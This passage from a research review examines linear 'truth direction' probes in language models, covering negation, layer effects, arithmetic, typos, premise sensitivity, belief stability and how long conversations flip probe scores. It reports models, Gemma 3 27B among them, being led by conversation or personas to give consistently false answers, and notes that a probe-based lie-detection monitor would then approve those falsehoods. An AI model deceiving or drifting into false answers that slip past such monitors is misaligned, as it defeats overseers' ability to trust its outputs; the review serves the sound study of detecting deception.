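where $\mu_{\text{topic}}$ is the average hidden state for the topic, $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. They chose the two directions, $t_G$ and $t_P$, to bring the predicted hidden states as close as possible to the real ones.

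The general direction $t_G$ depends only on truth, while $t_P$ depends on the product $\tau p$. This product is 1 for both "Paris is in France" (true and affirmative) and "Paris is not in France" (false and negated), and −1 for both versions of "Paris is in Australia". So $t_P$ depends on whether the statement would be true with any "not" removed, which for these sentences is the same as Marks and Tegmark's association.

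Bürger and colleagues tested the directions at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B on topics held out from fitting. The AUROC of $t_G$ was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. For $t_P$, it was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones.

Their equation also shows when an affirmative probe will fail. The class-mean difference is $2(t_G + t_P)$ for affirmative statements and $2(t_G - t_P)$ for negated ones. If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are perpendicular, as they roughly were at this layer, the cosine between the two differences is

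$$\cos\theta = \frac{\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2}{\lVert t_G\rVert^2 + \lVert t_P\rVert^2}$$

When $t_P$ is longer, the cosine is negative and the probe gets negated statements backwards. When the two are equally long, the cosine is zero and the probe performs at chance on negated statements. When $t_G$ is longer, the probe works on them too. Marks and Tegmark had seen all three cases in LLaMA-2-13B, where the axes for cities and negated cities were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, then aligned in later layers.

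Affirmative statements alone cannot distinguish $t_G$ from $t_P$, so a probe trained only on them uses both. It can therefore fail on negated statements even if the truth axis within that layer has not turned or inverted. Logistic regression trained on both affirmative and negated statements separated true from false about as well as $t_G$. $t_G$ also worked on sentences with "and" or "or" and on German translations, none of which were in its training data.

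Affirmative and negated statements need slightly different cut-offs even along $t_G$, so it is not a perfect coordinate across negation. Bürger and colleagues therefore built a classifier that also detects whether a statement is negated and adjusts the cut-off. They trained it only on simple statements, then tested it on role-playing scenarios, such as one in which an estate agent has a reason to hide termites. It correctly classified 94% of 104 clear-cut lies and truthful replies, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

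### How the balance changes between layers

Most of these results come from a single layer of each model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters. They used nine tasks, from simple facts about cities to counting and arithmetic. Their most detailed results are for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers.

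Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers this inversion disappeared, and the probes transferred well to negated statements.

To explain this, Poulis and colleagues measured what fraction of the truth-related variance each direction accounted for. This is what remains after removing differences between topics and averaging over the statements in each class. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 0.38 of it and $t_G$ for about 0.1. At layer 12 each accounted for about 0.33, and by layer 16 $t_G$ accounted for more than $t_P$.

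These shares are roughly proportional to the squared lengths in the formula above. They imply an angle of about 126° between the affirmative and negated axes at layer 7, and 90° at layer 12. In the earlier two-dimensional example with $\sigma = 0.5$, a frozen probe has an AUROC of 0.05 after a turn of 126°, so the formula roughly predicts the near-total inversion in early layers.

The early layers are better described as containing the association between cities and countries but not yet combining it with the "not". Poulis and colleagues conclude instead that early probes mainly capture a sentence's polarity, meaning whether it is affirmative or negated. But a probe that only detected "not" would have an AUROC of 0.5 on negated statements, because all of them contain it. An AUROC near 0 on these statements requires information about which cities and countries belong together.

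They also argue that the two-dimensional subspace is a stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions. Bürger and colleagues chose layer 12 because true and false statements were furthest apart there relative to their scatter, but the two directions also happen to balance at that layer.

The same choice of layer may have affected the results of Bao and colleagues, who tested whether probes transferred from affirmative to negated statements on six topics. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and Bao and colleagues concluded that more capable models have more consistent truth directions. However, they used layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B, and a later layer might have done better. They also counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. Still, Marks and Tegmark found a similar effect of size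 when they compared "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. The directions separating true from false statements in the two sets were opposite in LLaMA-2-13B but the same in LLaMA-2-70B.

For simple facts, the probe direction becomes much more stable in later layers. Poulis and colleagues found that probes from different early layers pointed in different directions, while those from later layers were similar to one another. This is plausible because each layer adds to the hidden state, so a direction can persist if later layers don't change it. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for a probe of a model's preferences. A probe trained at any layer from 26 onwards predicted well at the other layers in that range, but probes transferred poorly between early and late layers.

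The most stable layers differ between models. Adarsh and colleagues found that truth directions with and without an accompanying passage were closest near layer 15 in their LLaMA and Mistral models, and between layers 20 and 25 in two smaller models. A direction can therefore be a reasonable coordinate for simple facts over a range of mid-to-late layers, but researchers have to find that range separately for each model.

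### Counting and arithmetic

The nine tasks also test whether a direction still works when a statement takes more steps to check. Ying and colleagues varied the kind of truth, whereas the first six tasks here are all about where cities are located. The last column of the table gives the share of variance in Llama-3.1-8B's layer 25 hidden states that lay along each task's own probe direction.

| Task | Example | Variance along probe direction |
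|---|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. | 17.0% |
| One negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | 13.6% |
| Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. | 29.3% |
| Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. | 3.3% |
| Counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | 1.1% |
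| Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany and 1 in Greece: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin, Boston. | 1.1% |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | 1.0% |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | 0.7% |
| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | 0.5% |

Probes became nearly perfect on the first four tasks in the early to middle layers. On the other five, truth became readable only in later layers. Counting over two cities may be easy because the model can check whether both cities are in the country without counting. Probe performance dropped when the list grew to three cities and fell only a little further with longer lists.

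A probe trained on two-city lists had an AUROC of 0.57 on five-city lists at layer 25, while one trained on five-city lists reached 0.82. In arithmetic, probes trained on one operation likewise did worse on two operations and worse still on three, and a probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three. The directions for counting over longer lists and for arithmetic also converged less in later layers than those for simple facts.

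In the counting result, the refitted probe did better, so the useful direction had changed. But its score was still far from perfect, so some of the information was also either missing or not linearly readable.

The model may not have computed the count. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' own answers, so we cannot tell whether a probe measures the model's belief wrongly or the model has no belief about the answer. If the model has not computed a result, a good belief probe should give that result an intermediate score, and the probe's AUROC for correctness should be low. Harder statements were also longer, which could explain part of the decline.

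### Asking whether a statement is correct

Poulis and colleagues also compared bare statements with prompts that asked "Is the following correct?", gave the statement and ended with "Answer:". They read the hidden state at the last token, which was the full stop in the bare version and the colon in the other. For simple facts, the two probes' weights were almost perpendicular.

Probes trained on prompts that asked whether the statement was "TRUE or FALSE", or whether the model could evaluate it, had directions closely aligned with those for "Is the following correct?" The wording of an instruction therefore matters much less than whether the prompt has this question-and-answer form.

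New probes could still detect truth under every template, although for some tasks the signal appeared in later layers or was less clear. Probes trained on the bare statements and not retrained got worse on arithmetic but still worked. Their performance dropped sharply in particular layers on single facts and negated facts, and was much worse across all layers on the counting tasks. The low cosines therefore make the change for simple facts look larger than it is, as ordinary cosines did in comparisons between subjects.

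The researchers checked whether the final punctuation mark caused the turn. Replacing the colon after "Answer" with a full stop made almost no difference. But when they removed "Answer" and ended the prompt at the statement, the direction was closely aligned with the one for bare statements. The question was still in the prompt, so asking it does not turn the direction by itself.

A token cannot attend to later tokens, so the hidden state at the statement's full stop is the same whether or not "Answer:" follows. A single prompt therefore has two truth directions. The one at the end of the statement is close to the direction for bare statements, and the one at the colon after "Answer" is nearly perpendicular to it. Marks and Tegmark's swapping experiment had also separated these two positions. Much of the apparent effect of instructions thus comes from where researchers read the hidden state.

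The instruction does have some effect at the answer position. Poulis and colleagues also tested prompts that kept the statement and "Answer:" but opened with either a meaningless sentence ("Green table running bright.") or an instruction only to read the sentence. Both openings rotated the direction away from the one for bare statements, but less than the questions about correctness did.

Those questions also improved transfer between some tasks. At layer 25, the average AUROC of a one-operation arithmetic probe on the first three factual tasks rose from 0.96 to 1.0. A two-operation probe, which had transferred weakly without instructions, reached 0.96. The meaningless and reading prompts did not produce these gains. In the Gemma models, transfer improved mainly when probes trained on counting were tested on simple facts. The tasks may share a direction here because the model is preparing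 the same kind of answer to all of them. If so, the probe may be detecting the upcoming "yes" or "no", which is a poor guide to belief whenever a model has a reason to answer falsely.

### Typos, word order and translation

Haller and colleagues changed how statements were written while trying to keep their meaning. They added typos or stray punctuation, rearranged sentences into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"), and translated them into French and Spanish. They tested ten models on four datasets and trained new probes on each altered version.

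They measured how unfamiliar a text of $N$ tokens was to a model by its perplexity:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_{<i})\right)$$

$P(u_i \mid u_{<i})$ is the probability the model gives to token $u_i$ given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

Probes in Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's unaltered statements. AUROC fell as typos, punctuation and unusual word order raised the statements' perplexity. Translation lowered AUROC more sharply without measurably raising perplexity. On multiple-choice exam questions, AUROC fell about as steeply for questions the model had answered correctly as for the full set.

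Haller and colleagues conclude that models' knowledge depends heavily on superficial resemblance to their training text. Since they refitted the probes each time, the results show a loss of readable information rather than a change in its direction. But they chose the best layer using the original statements and kept it for the altered ones. A model may need more layers to process garbled text, so some of the information could have been readable in later layers. Some changes may also have altered the facts. For example, a typo in a chemical symbol can make a true statement false.

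The decline also varied greatly between models. On Azaria and Mitchell's statements, it was more than 20 times as steep in Llama 3.1 70B as in Gemma 3 4B, where it was indistinguishable from zero. Bürger and colleagues' results also suggest that translation need not do much harm. Their classifier, trained only on English, was a few percentage points less accurate on German statements. A native speaker checked those translations, whereas Haller and colleagues relied on machine translation, so translation errors may explain part of the difference.

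## How a belief score should respond to evidence in the text

A statement's belief score should change when the text gives evidence about the statement, as when someone unlocks the door in the earlier example, but not when the text is translated or has typos, since these don't change the facts. To tell proper updating from a failing axis, we first need to know whether each text should raise the score, lower it, or leave it unchanged.

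### Belief in a hypothesis, alone and after a premise

Schouten and colleagues use the hypothesis $H$, "In New York, days are shortest in December", and the premise $Q$, "December is during the winter for New York". They distinguish three degrees of belief in $H$. The prior belief, $P(H)$, ignores the premise. The conditional belief, $P(H \mid Q)$, takes the premise as true because the text asserts it. The marginal belief relies on the model's own view of the premise:

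$$P(H \mid Q)\,P(Q) + P(H \mid \neg Q)\,P(\neg Q)$$

Suppose a model gives $Q$ a probability of 0.95, and gives $H$ a probability of 0.9 if $Q$ is true and 0.2 if $Q$ is false. Its conditional belief in $H$ is 0.9 after a text that calls $Q$ correct and 0.2 after one that calls $Q$ incorrect. Its marginal belief in $H$ is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.865 in both cases, because neither text changes the model's probability for $Q$.

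The marginal sum equals $P(H)$ by the laws of probability, so a perfectly coherent reasoner would not change its belief in $H$. A language model still might, if it had not connected the seasons with the length of the day until it read about them in the premise.

Both kinds of response are legitimate. Conditional belief suits a story or a thought experiment, and marginal belief suits a text from a source the model has no reason to trust. Some cases fall in between, where the model partly trusts the text.

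### Four error scores

Schouten and colleagues tested probes on Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and two versions of OLMo-7B, one of them trained to follow instructions. They used two datasets. EntailmentBank has school science questions with facts that support the right answer, which a model may already know. SNLI has pairs of sentences about images the model cannot see, so the model depends on the first sentence of each pair, the premise.

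Schouten and colleagues used two versions of every premise and hypothesis, one calling it "correct" and one calling it "incorrect". The probes took as input the hidden state at the full stop after that word. Some probes were trained on hypotheses alone, and others on hypotheses that followed a premise called correct.

Let $p(h)$ be the probe's score for the hypothesis alone and $p(h; q^+)$ its score after a premise called correct. The difference is the premise effect:

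$$PE = p(h; q^+) - p(h)$$

The four error scores are multiples of this effect. The first two measure how far the score moves after text that has no bearing on the hypothesis, either a premise with its letters replaced at random ($\tilde q$) or an unrelated premise ($q'$):

$$E_1 = \left|\frac{p(h;\tilde q) - p(h)}{PE}\right|, \qquad E_2 = \left|\frac{p(h;q') - p(h)}{PE}\right|$$

Suppose a hypothesis scores 0.5 alone, 0.8 after its premise and 0.7 after random letters. The premise raises the score by 0.3 and the random letters raise it by 0.2, so $E_1$ is 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. Both scores should be zero.

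The other two use $q^-$, the same premise called incorrect:

$$E_3 = \max\left\{\frac{p(h;q^-) - p(h)}{PE},\, 0\right\}, \qquad E_4 = \left|\frac{p(h;q^-) - p(h;q^+)}{PE}\right|$$

$E_3$ should be zero for a conditional belief, because denying a premise should not push the belief score the same way as asserting it. $E_4$ should be zero for a marginal belief, because it should not matter whether the text asserts or denies the premise. They can't both be zero. If $r$ is the fraction inside $E_3$, then $E_4 = |r - 1|$, so $E_3 + E_4$ is exactly 1 when $r$ is between 0 and 1 and greater than 1 otherwise. A sum well above 1 therefore means that the belief score fits neither kind of belief, unless $r$ is negative. In that case, denying the premise has pushed the score the opposite way, as it may for a conditional belief.

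The table gives average errors for Llama-2-7B, leaving out extreme values, at the layer where each probe was most accurate.

| Dataset | Probe | Trained with premises? | $E_1$ (scrambled) | $E_2$ (unrelated) | $E_3$ | $E_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | Logistic regression | No | 1.04 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 1.36 |
| EntailmentBank | Logistic regression | Yes | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
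| EntailmentBank | Class-mean difference | No | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 1.28 |
| EntailmentBank | Class-mean difference | Yes | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 1.26 |
| SNLI | Logistic regression | No | 0.99 | 1.11 | 0.77 | 1.10 |
| SNLI | Logistic regression | Yes | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| SNLI | Class-mean difference | No | 0.99 | 1.10 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| SNLI | Class-mean difference | Yes | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

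For most probes trained without premises, a line of random letters moved the score about as far as the real premise did. For probes trained with premises, the random letters moved it between half and three quarters as far as the real premise. These probes also responded more strongly to the real premise, which may explain some of the improvement. The larger Llama model was not consistently better.

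The unrelated premises in EntailmentBank were distractors that the dataset's makers ranked as possibly relevant, so a good belief score might respond to some of them. It should not respond to random letters. But the probe may not be at fault if it does, because the model's own output probabilities had an $E_1$ of 0.96 on EntailmentBank and 1.18 on SNLI. If the model's answers shift after gibberish, a probe that also shifts may be measuring the model correctly.

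Real premises moved scores in the right direction on average. With logistic regression trained on EntailmentBank hypotheses alone, the average score was 0.78 after a premise that entailed the hypothesis and 0.24 after one that contradicted it. Without a premise, the average over both groups was 0.50. At every layer of Llama-2-7B, the probes that beat chance on this dataset also responded to premises. So these experiments did not find a direction that tracks prior belief alone, and even a direction fitted on isolated statements partly reflects the context.

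The low $E_3$ on EntailmentBank fits conditional belief. On SNLI, the probes trained with premises had a low $E_4$ instead, probably because the content of the premise affected the score and the word "incorrect" mostly did not. With logistic regression, hypotheses that followed from the premise averaged 0.90 when the text called the premise correct and 0.81 when the text called it incorrect. Marginal belief would also produce a low $E_4$, but a model with no belief of its own about an unseen image should have stayed much closer to its starting point of 0.51.

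Researchers who interpret a change in the score as a change in belief should also measure how much irrelevant text of the same length as the argument moves the score. A shift of 0.2 after an argument is weak evidence that the belief changed if random letters produce the same shift.

### Moving the premise along the direction

These results don't show whether the model uses the direction when it works out what follows from a premise. To test this, Schouten and colleagues took EntailmentBank premises described as correct and shifted their hidden states towards "false" in layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B, at the word "correct" and the full stop after it. The size of the shift was the distance between the average true and false hidden states. They then scored the hypothesis along the same direction.

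Scores fell for hypotheses that the premises entailed and rose for those they contradicted. The largest change was a drop of about ten percentage points. If later tokens had simply copied the push, both sets of scores would have fallen. This suggests that the model combines the premise's position with how the premise and hypothesis are related.

This is better evidence that the model uses the direction than an accurate probe would be, but it supports only a partial role for the direction. The experiment measured another probe score, so it does not show that the model's answers changed. The logistic-regression direction also had a smaller effect than the class-mean difference, as one would expect from Sadeghi and Becker's comparison of probing and steering.

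### Changing the labels instead of the text

Philosophers have a related idea of stability, which is that a belief should survive small changes in the evidence. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, took this idea from Hannes Leitgeb and tested it by changing a probe's training labels. They used true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, along with two kinds of statements that are neither true nor false. Fictional statements come from well-known stories, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." Synthetic statements use invented names that no model should have seen, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

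They first trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. Then they relabelled the synthetic statements as true and trained a second probe on the same hidden states. They counted the true statements that the first probe classified as true but the second did not, which they call retractions. They repeated this with the fictional statements.

Across 16 models, relabelling synthetic statements made the probe retract 2.1% of true test statements about cities, 4.5% of those about medicines and 32.7% of those about word meanings. The retracted statements about word meanings were 47% of the true ones the first probe had accepted. Relabelling fictional definitions made the probe retract only 4.1%. One likely reason is that the hidden states of synthetic statements lie close to those of true and false ones, while fictional statements form a more distant group that a probe can reclassify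 without changing how it classifies the rest.

This method changes only the researcher's definition of "true". The text, the model and the hidden states stay the same, so the model retracts nothing, despite the name. The method therefore tests where a boundary between classes can go. Testing persistence would instead require freezing the probe and changing the context or the model.

Relabelling some statements can turn a probe direction by 90 degrees even when no hidden state moves. Suppose there are equal numbers of true statements at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and synthetic ones at (0, 3). With the synthetic statements labelled "not true", the class-mean difference is (1, 0) − (−0.5, 1.5) = (1.5, −1.5). With them labelled "true", it is (0.5, 1.5) − (−1, 0) = (1.5, 1.5), which is perpendicular to the first. A frozen probe with weights (1, 0) still separates true from false perfectly.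 If each cut-off lies midway between the class averages, both class-mean probes accept every true statement, so there are no retractions. The nearly perpendicular directions that Dies and colleagues found for word definitions therefore would not by themselves show that the truth axis was unstable.

Retractions happen when the probe cannot group the true and synthetic statements together without letting in others, so it excludes some true ones. This was more likely for the word definitions, which included 3,500 synthetic statements and only 2,469 true ones. In the other two subjects, true statements outnumbered synthetic ones. These counts can't be the whole explanation, though, since there were nearly as many fictional definitions as true ones.

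The 32.7% figure is also sensitive to the procedure. In an expanded analysis of 21 models, which appear to include the original 16, relabelling synthetic definitions led to 522 retractions (4.1%) instead of 3,233. Adding models can't lower a count, so the procedure must also have changed. Using the class-mean difference on the original 16 models reversed the pattern, with the most retractions after relabelling fictional statements and the fewest for word definitions. Dies and colleagues attribute this to the method's dependence on class averages. They may be right, but the hidden states were the same, so a retraction rate reflects the probe at least as much as the model.

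### A graded measure of stability

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, changed the text instead of the labels. A model might give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief about Oslo would then be more fragile than its belief about Paris. In Leitgeb's theory, a belief $P$ is stable if it stays above a threshold $t$ given any single statement $x$ that one does not disbelieve. The graded measure is the share of such statements for which this holds:

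$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of statements } x \text{ with } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of statements } x}$$

Here $x$ ranges over every statement other than $P$ that a probe classifies as true or as neither true nor false. A second probe computes $\Pr(P \mid x)$ from the hidden states for the sentence "Given $x$, $P$." The threshold is the lowest probability of truth among the statements the first probe classifies as true. With three classes, the threshold can be as low as a third.

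This improves on the retraction counts because the labels stay fixed while the model processes a new context, and each statement gets its own score instead of contributing to one rate for a whole subject. Across 12 models, the median stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for word definitions. A second way of estimating $\Pr(P \mid x)$ ranked statements similarly but put most scores closer to 1, so these levels depend on the estimation method.

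The probability of $P$ alone explained 39% to 47% of the variation in stability. The remaining variation was partly consistent between models, with a positive correlation in 99% of model pairs, although the typical correlation was only 0.23 to 0.31. The readings almost never satisfied the laws of the paper's three-valued probability theory exactly, but the corrections needed to satisfy them were typically only 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points per probability.

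A more serious problem is that the second probe's training labels ignore relevance. "Given $x$, $P$" gets the same label as $P$ if $x$ is true or synthetic, and "neither" if $x$ is false. "Given Lagos is in Peru, Oslo is in Norway" is labeled "neither", just like "Given Oslo is in Sweden, Oslo is in Norway", although only the premise about Sweden bears on where Oslo is. A probe that learned these labels perfectly would lower its score after any false premise, which is the kind of mistake $E_2$ counts. Low stability may therefore reflect either proper updating or oversensitivity.

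To test whether the stability measure predicts behaviour, Dies and colleagues paired statements that had similar probabilities but different stability. They asked the model to judge each statement and then challenged its answer three times. The model's answer probabilities moved more for the less stable statements in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject (83.3%). The effects were small, with medians of 0.011 to 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 24 of the 36 confidence intervals included zero. Greater stability is not always better, because a false belief that survives all counterevidence would have a perfect score.

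## When a belief score flips during a conversation

Schouten and colleagues put a short premise before each hypothesis. Lampinen and colleagues put a whole conversation before each question and found a stronger effect. For some questions, the right answer scored above the wrong one at the start of the conversation and below it at the end. If the score measures belief, the model's beliefs changed during the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues doubt that they did, and there are other possible explanations.

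### Scoring both answers

Their main model was Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight chat model from Google with 27 billion parameters. They added each yes/no question to the conversation as the user's next message, filled in "Yes" and "No" in turn as the reply, and scored both answers with a logistic-regression probe trained on general factual questions. The margin score is the difference between the two:

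$$m = s(h_{\text{right}}) - s(h_{\text{wrong}}) = w^{\top}(h_{\text{right}} - h_{\text{wrong}})$$

Suppose the right answer scores 2 and the wrong one −1, so the margin is 3. If a conversation lowers both scores by 2, to 0 and −3, the margin is still 3. A shift that affects both answers equally, such as the one Sturgeon and colleagues saw with chat formatting, therefore doesn't change the margin. But if the scores become −2 and 0, the margin is −2, and the probe now ranks the wrong answer higher.

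In each set of questions, the right answer was "Yes" for half and "No" for the other half. A probe may partly detect the word "Yes", which would raise the margin on questions where "Yes" is right and lower it equally on the others. With an even split, these effects cancel in the average.

### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues first tried a game in which the user announced that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. In two example exchanges that followed, the model said that the Fortune 500 companies were in Antarctica and that the Earth was larger than the sun. Gemma's accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, so it mostly followed the instruction. The margins of a probe fitted without any preceding conversation also flipped within a few turns.

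The probe had apparently learned something closer to "the right reply here" than to "true", since the two always coincide in ordinary questions. The flipped score therefore does not show that Gemma now believed the Earth was larger than the sun. To separate the two properties, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day prompts to the probe's training data and kept labelling the answers by the facts. Jayabahu similarly fitted probes on allies and rivals together.

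### Consciousness and chakras

The main experiments used the improved probe on two conversations. In one, the user and the model discussed whether the model was conscious. The other was about chakras, which some spiritual traditions describe as energy centres in the body. The researchers replayed prewritten scripts, but conversations that the model generated itself had a similar effect.

In both cases, the margins for questions about the conversation's subject went from positive to negative, while those for general factual questions stayed positive. The consciousness conversation also lowered the scores of both right and wrong answers, but the wrong answers still ended up clearly higher than the right ones. The flips appeared at every layer where the probe worked reliably on general factual questions, from about layer 24 onwards. The simpler probe, without opposite-day training, gave similar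 results.

Gemma's own answers changed too. The table gives its accuracy on each set of questions.

| Questions about | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

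Gemma's accuracy after the chakras conversation was 0%, while guessing would give about 50%, so it was consistently giving the wrong answers. The conversation also affected results on questions about the model's identity, though identity was not its subject.

The probe was appealing because it might give the right answer when the output was wrong, as contrast-consistent search had done when UnifiedQA was given misleading examples. Here the probe was wrong along with the output, so a monitor that relied on it would have approved many of the false answers.

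### Arguments, stories and a correction

In a scripted argument, two copies of a model took opposite sides on whether they were conscious. The margins flipped back and forth as the model played each role.

Fiction changed the margins much less than the conversations did. The researchers had the user ask for a science-fiction story and filled in the story as the model's reply. The margins hardly changed after a story about a civilisation inside the sun, and changed somewhat more after one in which a language model also named Gemma became conscious.

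The flips were partly reversible. At the end of the chakras conversation, the researchers added a message telling the model that it had been under evaluation and asking it to report any problems with its replies. They also supplied a reply in which the model criticised its earlier replies. The margins on chakra questions recovered substantially, but not enough to put the right answers clearly ahead again. Unexpectedly, the margins on general questions shrank, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

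### Smaller models and another kind of probe

The 12B version of Gemma 3 showed similar but somewhat weaker flips, and the 4B version showed little reliable change. Larger models may adapt more to a conversation, or the smallest may be worse at following one. Lampinen and colleagues also reproduced the opposite-day flip in Alibaba's Qwen3 14B. They could not test the consciousness conversation on Qwen because it got only 52.2% of those questions right to begin with.

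The researchers then tried contrast-consistent search. Of 100 runs, they kept the 70 that classified at least 90% of held-out general questions correctly. After a long conversation, many of these directions did worse than chance on questions about the conversation's subject, and many did worse than chance on general questions too. Whether a direction stays accurate on general questions therefore depends on how researchers find it.

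### Steering that reverses

For steering, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a different direction at the token just before the answer, which predicted whether the factual answer to a question was "Yes". With no preceding conversation, pushing Gemma's hidden state along that direction made the model more likely to say "Yes". The push had roughly the same effect after the consciousness conversation, but after the chakras conversation it made "No" more likely.

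The direction may have kept its meaning while the model began to use it in reverse. On opposite day, a model that represents the factual answer as "Yes" should say "No", so pushing the hidden state towards "Yes" would produce "No". Gemma answered every chakra question wrongly after that conversation, so it may have been reversing its answers in a similar way. This explanation is speculative, and it does little to explain the margin scores, which come from a different direction and a different token.

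### Did the axis move, or only some statements?

The general questions served as controls. Their right answers still scored higher than the wrong ones on the same axis in the same conversation, so the result looks most like the movement of particular statements, out of the four kinds of change in the two-dimensional example.

Other probes also keep working as a conversation goes on. *Don't Ask* (2026) tested probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models, using conversations in which instructions pushed the model towards one end or the other of each scale. On turns 2 to 10, the probes still separated the two ends in all 32 combinations of model and concept, and the difference was statistically significant in 31. The gap shrank for two concepts, including interest, where it fell from 3.2 standard deviations at the first turn to 2.4 afterwards.

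The chakra questions may have moved along the general axis because the model's view of chakras changed, or because the axis measures something other than the model's view. Both explanations are consistent with the axis having survived.

### A changed belief or a role?

If the conversation changed what Gemma treats as true, it should also change the decisions that depend on that belief. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect in larger models but did not examine their hidden states. After ten rounds of debate on moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5's stated positions had shifted by 54.7% and the positions implied by its actions by 40.6%. After Grok 4 read texts from the opposing side on political issues, the figures were 27.2% and 23.3%. These results are consistent with a change of belief, but a model that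 was playing a role could also change both its statements and its actions to fit that role.

Lampinen and colleagues prefer the explanation that the model is playing a role. If the score follows the role, it should change as soon as the role does. The two-sided argument is good evidence for this explanation, because a settled belief would not reverse with every change of speaker. Their other evidence is less decisive. They note that replayed scripts worked about as well as the model's own conversations, but a text that someone else wrote can also persuade a reader. The results for stories labelled as fiction and for corrections also fit changing beliefs, because a sensible reader would discount the fiction and reconsider after a correction.

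A model's role can change quickly. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used an axis to measure how far three models drifted from their usual assistant character. They drifted furthest in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The paper concludes that the latest message matters more than the model's earlier position. However, each message also reflects the conversation before it, and the axis measures character rather than truth.

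If the role-play explanation is right, the factuality direction may have meant "true according to the character the model is playing" throughout the conversation. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* found a similar direction for preferences, also in Gemma 3 27B, by training a probe to predict which tasks the model would choose as an ordinary assistant. Harmful responses scored 4.52 points below harmless ones, but 1.15 points above them when a prompt gave the model an evil persona.

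The same direction still predicted the evil persona's preferences, though weakly, with a correlation of 0.24. The ordinary assistant's preferences would have been a worse predictor, since their correlation with the evil persona's was −0.15. Steering along the direction also changed the choices of every persona tested. On average, the chance that the model chose the favoured task rose from about 5% with the strongest negative steering to 95% with the strongest positive steering. The flipped score was thus a correct reading of a different character's preferences. There is no comparable evidence yet for the factuality direction after a long conversation.

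### An expected answer or a stand-in for truth?

The probe may instead follow the answer that the context calls for, regardless of who believes it. This would explain why the simple probe flipped on opposite day. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) reports a related effect in short dialogues where the user asks again, agrees or objects. Tran trained a probe on the first turn to predict whether the model's answer was correct, then froze it. In Qwen2.5-7B, the score rose both when the model corrected a mistake and when it repeated one. Tran concludes that the score follows the answer the model keeps, not the truth.

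Overfitting could produce the same pattern. A probe that has memorised which first answers were wrong gives them very low scores, so almost any later hidden state scores higher. The effect persisted on held-out questions in Qwen2.5-7B but not in four other models.

The improved probe's results in the conversation experiments are harder to explain this way, because its training data included opposite day, a context that called for false answers. But training on opposite day teaches the probe to disregard an explicit instruction to answer falsely, and this may not carry over to expectations that build up from what the model has already said. Announcing opposite day at the end of the chakras conversation would help separate the explanations, because it would change the expected answers without changing the character's view of chakras.

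More generally, the direction may track any property that accompanies truth in the training data. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested three such properties by building questions on which each one pointed away from the truth:

- Likelihood: a scoring rule and several worked examples make the false answer more probable.
- Persona belief: the prompt describes a character who privately believes, for instance, that 7 × 6 = 13.
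- Compliance: the model has to answer in square brackets, and only the wrong answer does so.

They also had models play 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. For each question, they placed a true and a false answer after the same character prompt, so the prompt could not reveal which was which. The table gives AUROCs for three linear probes in Llama 3.3 70B.

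| Training data | Characters | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
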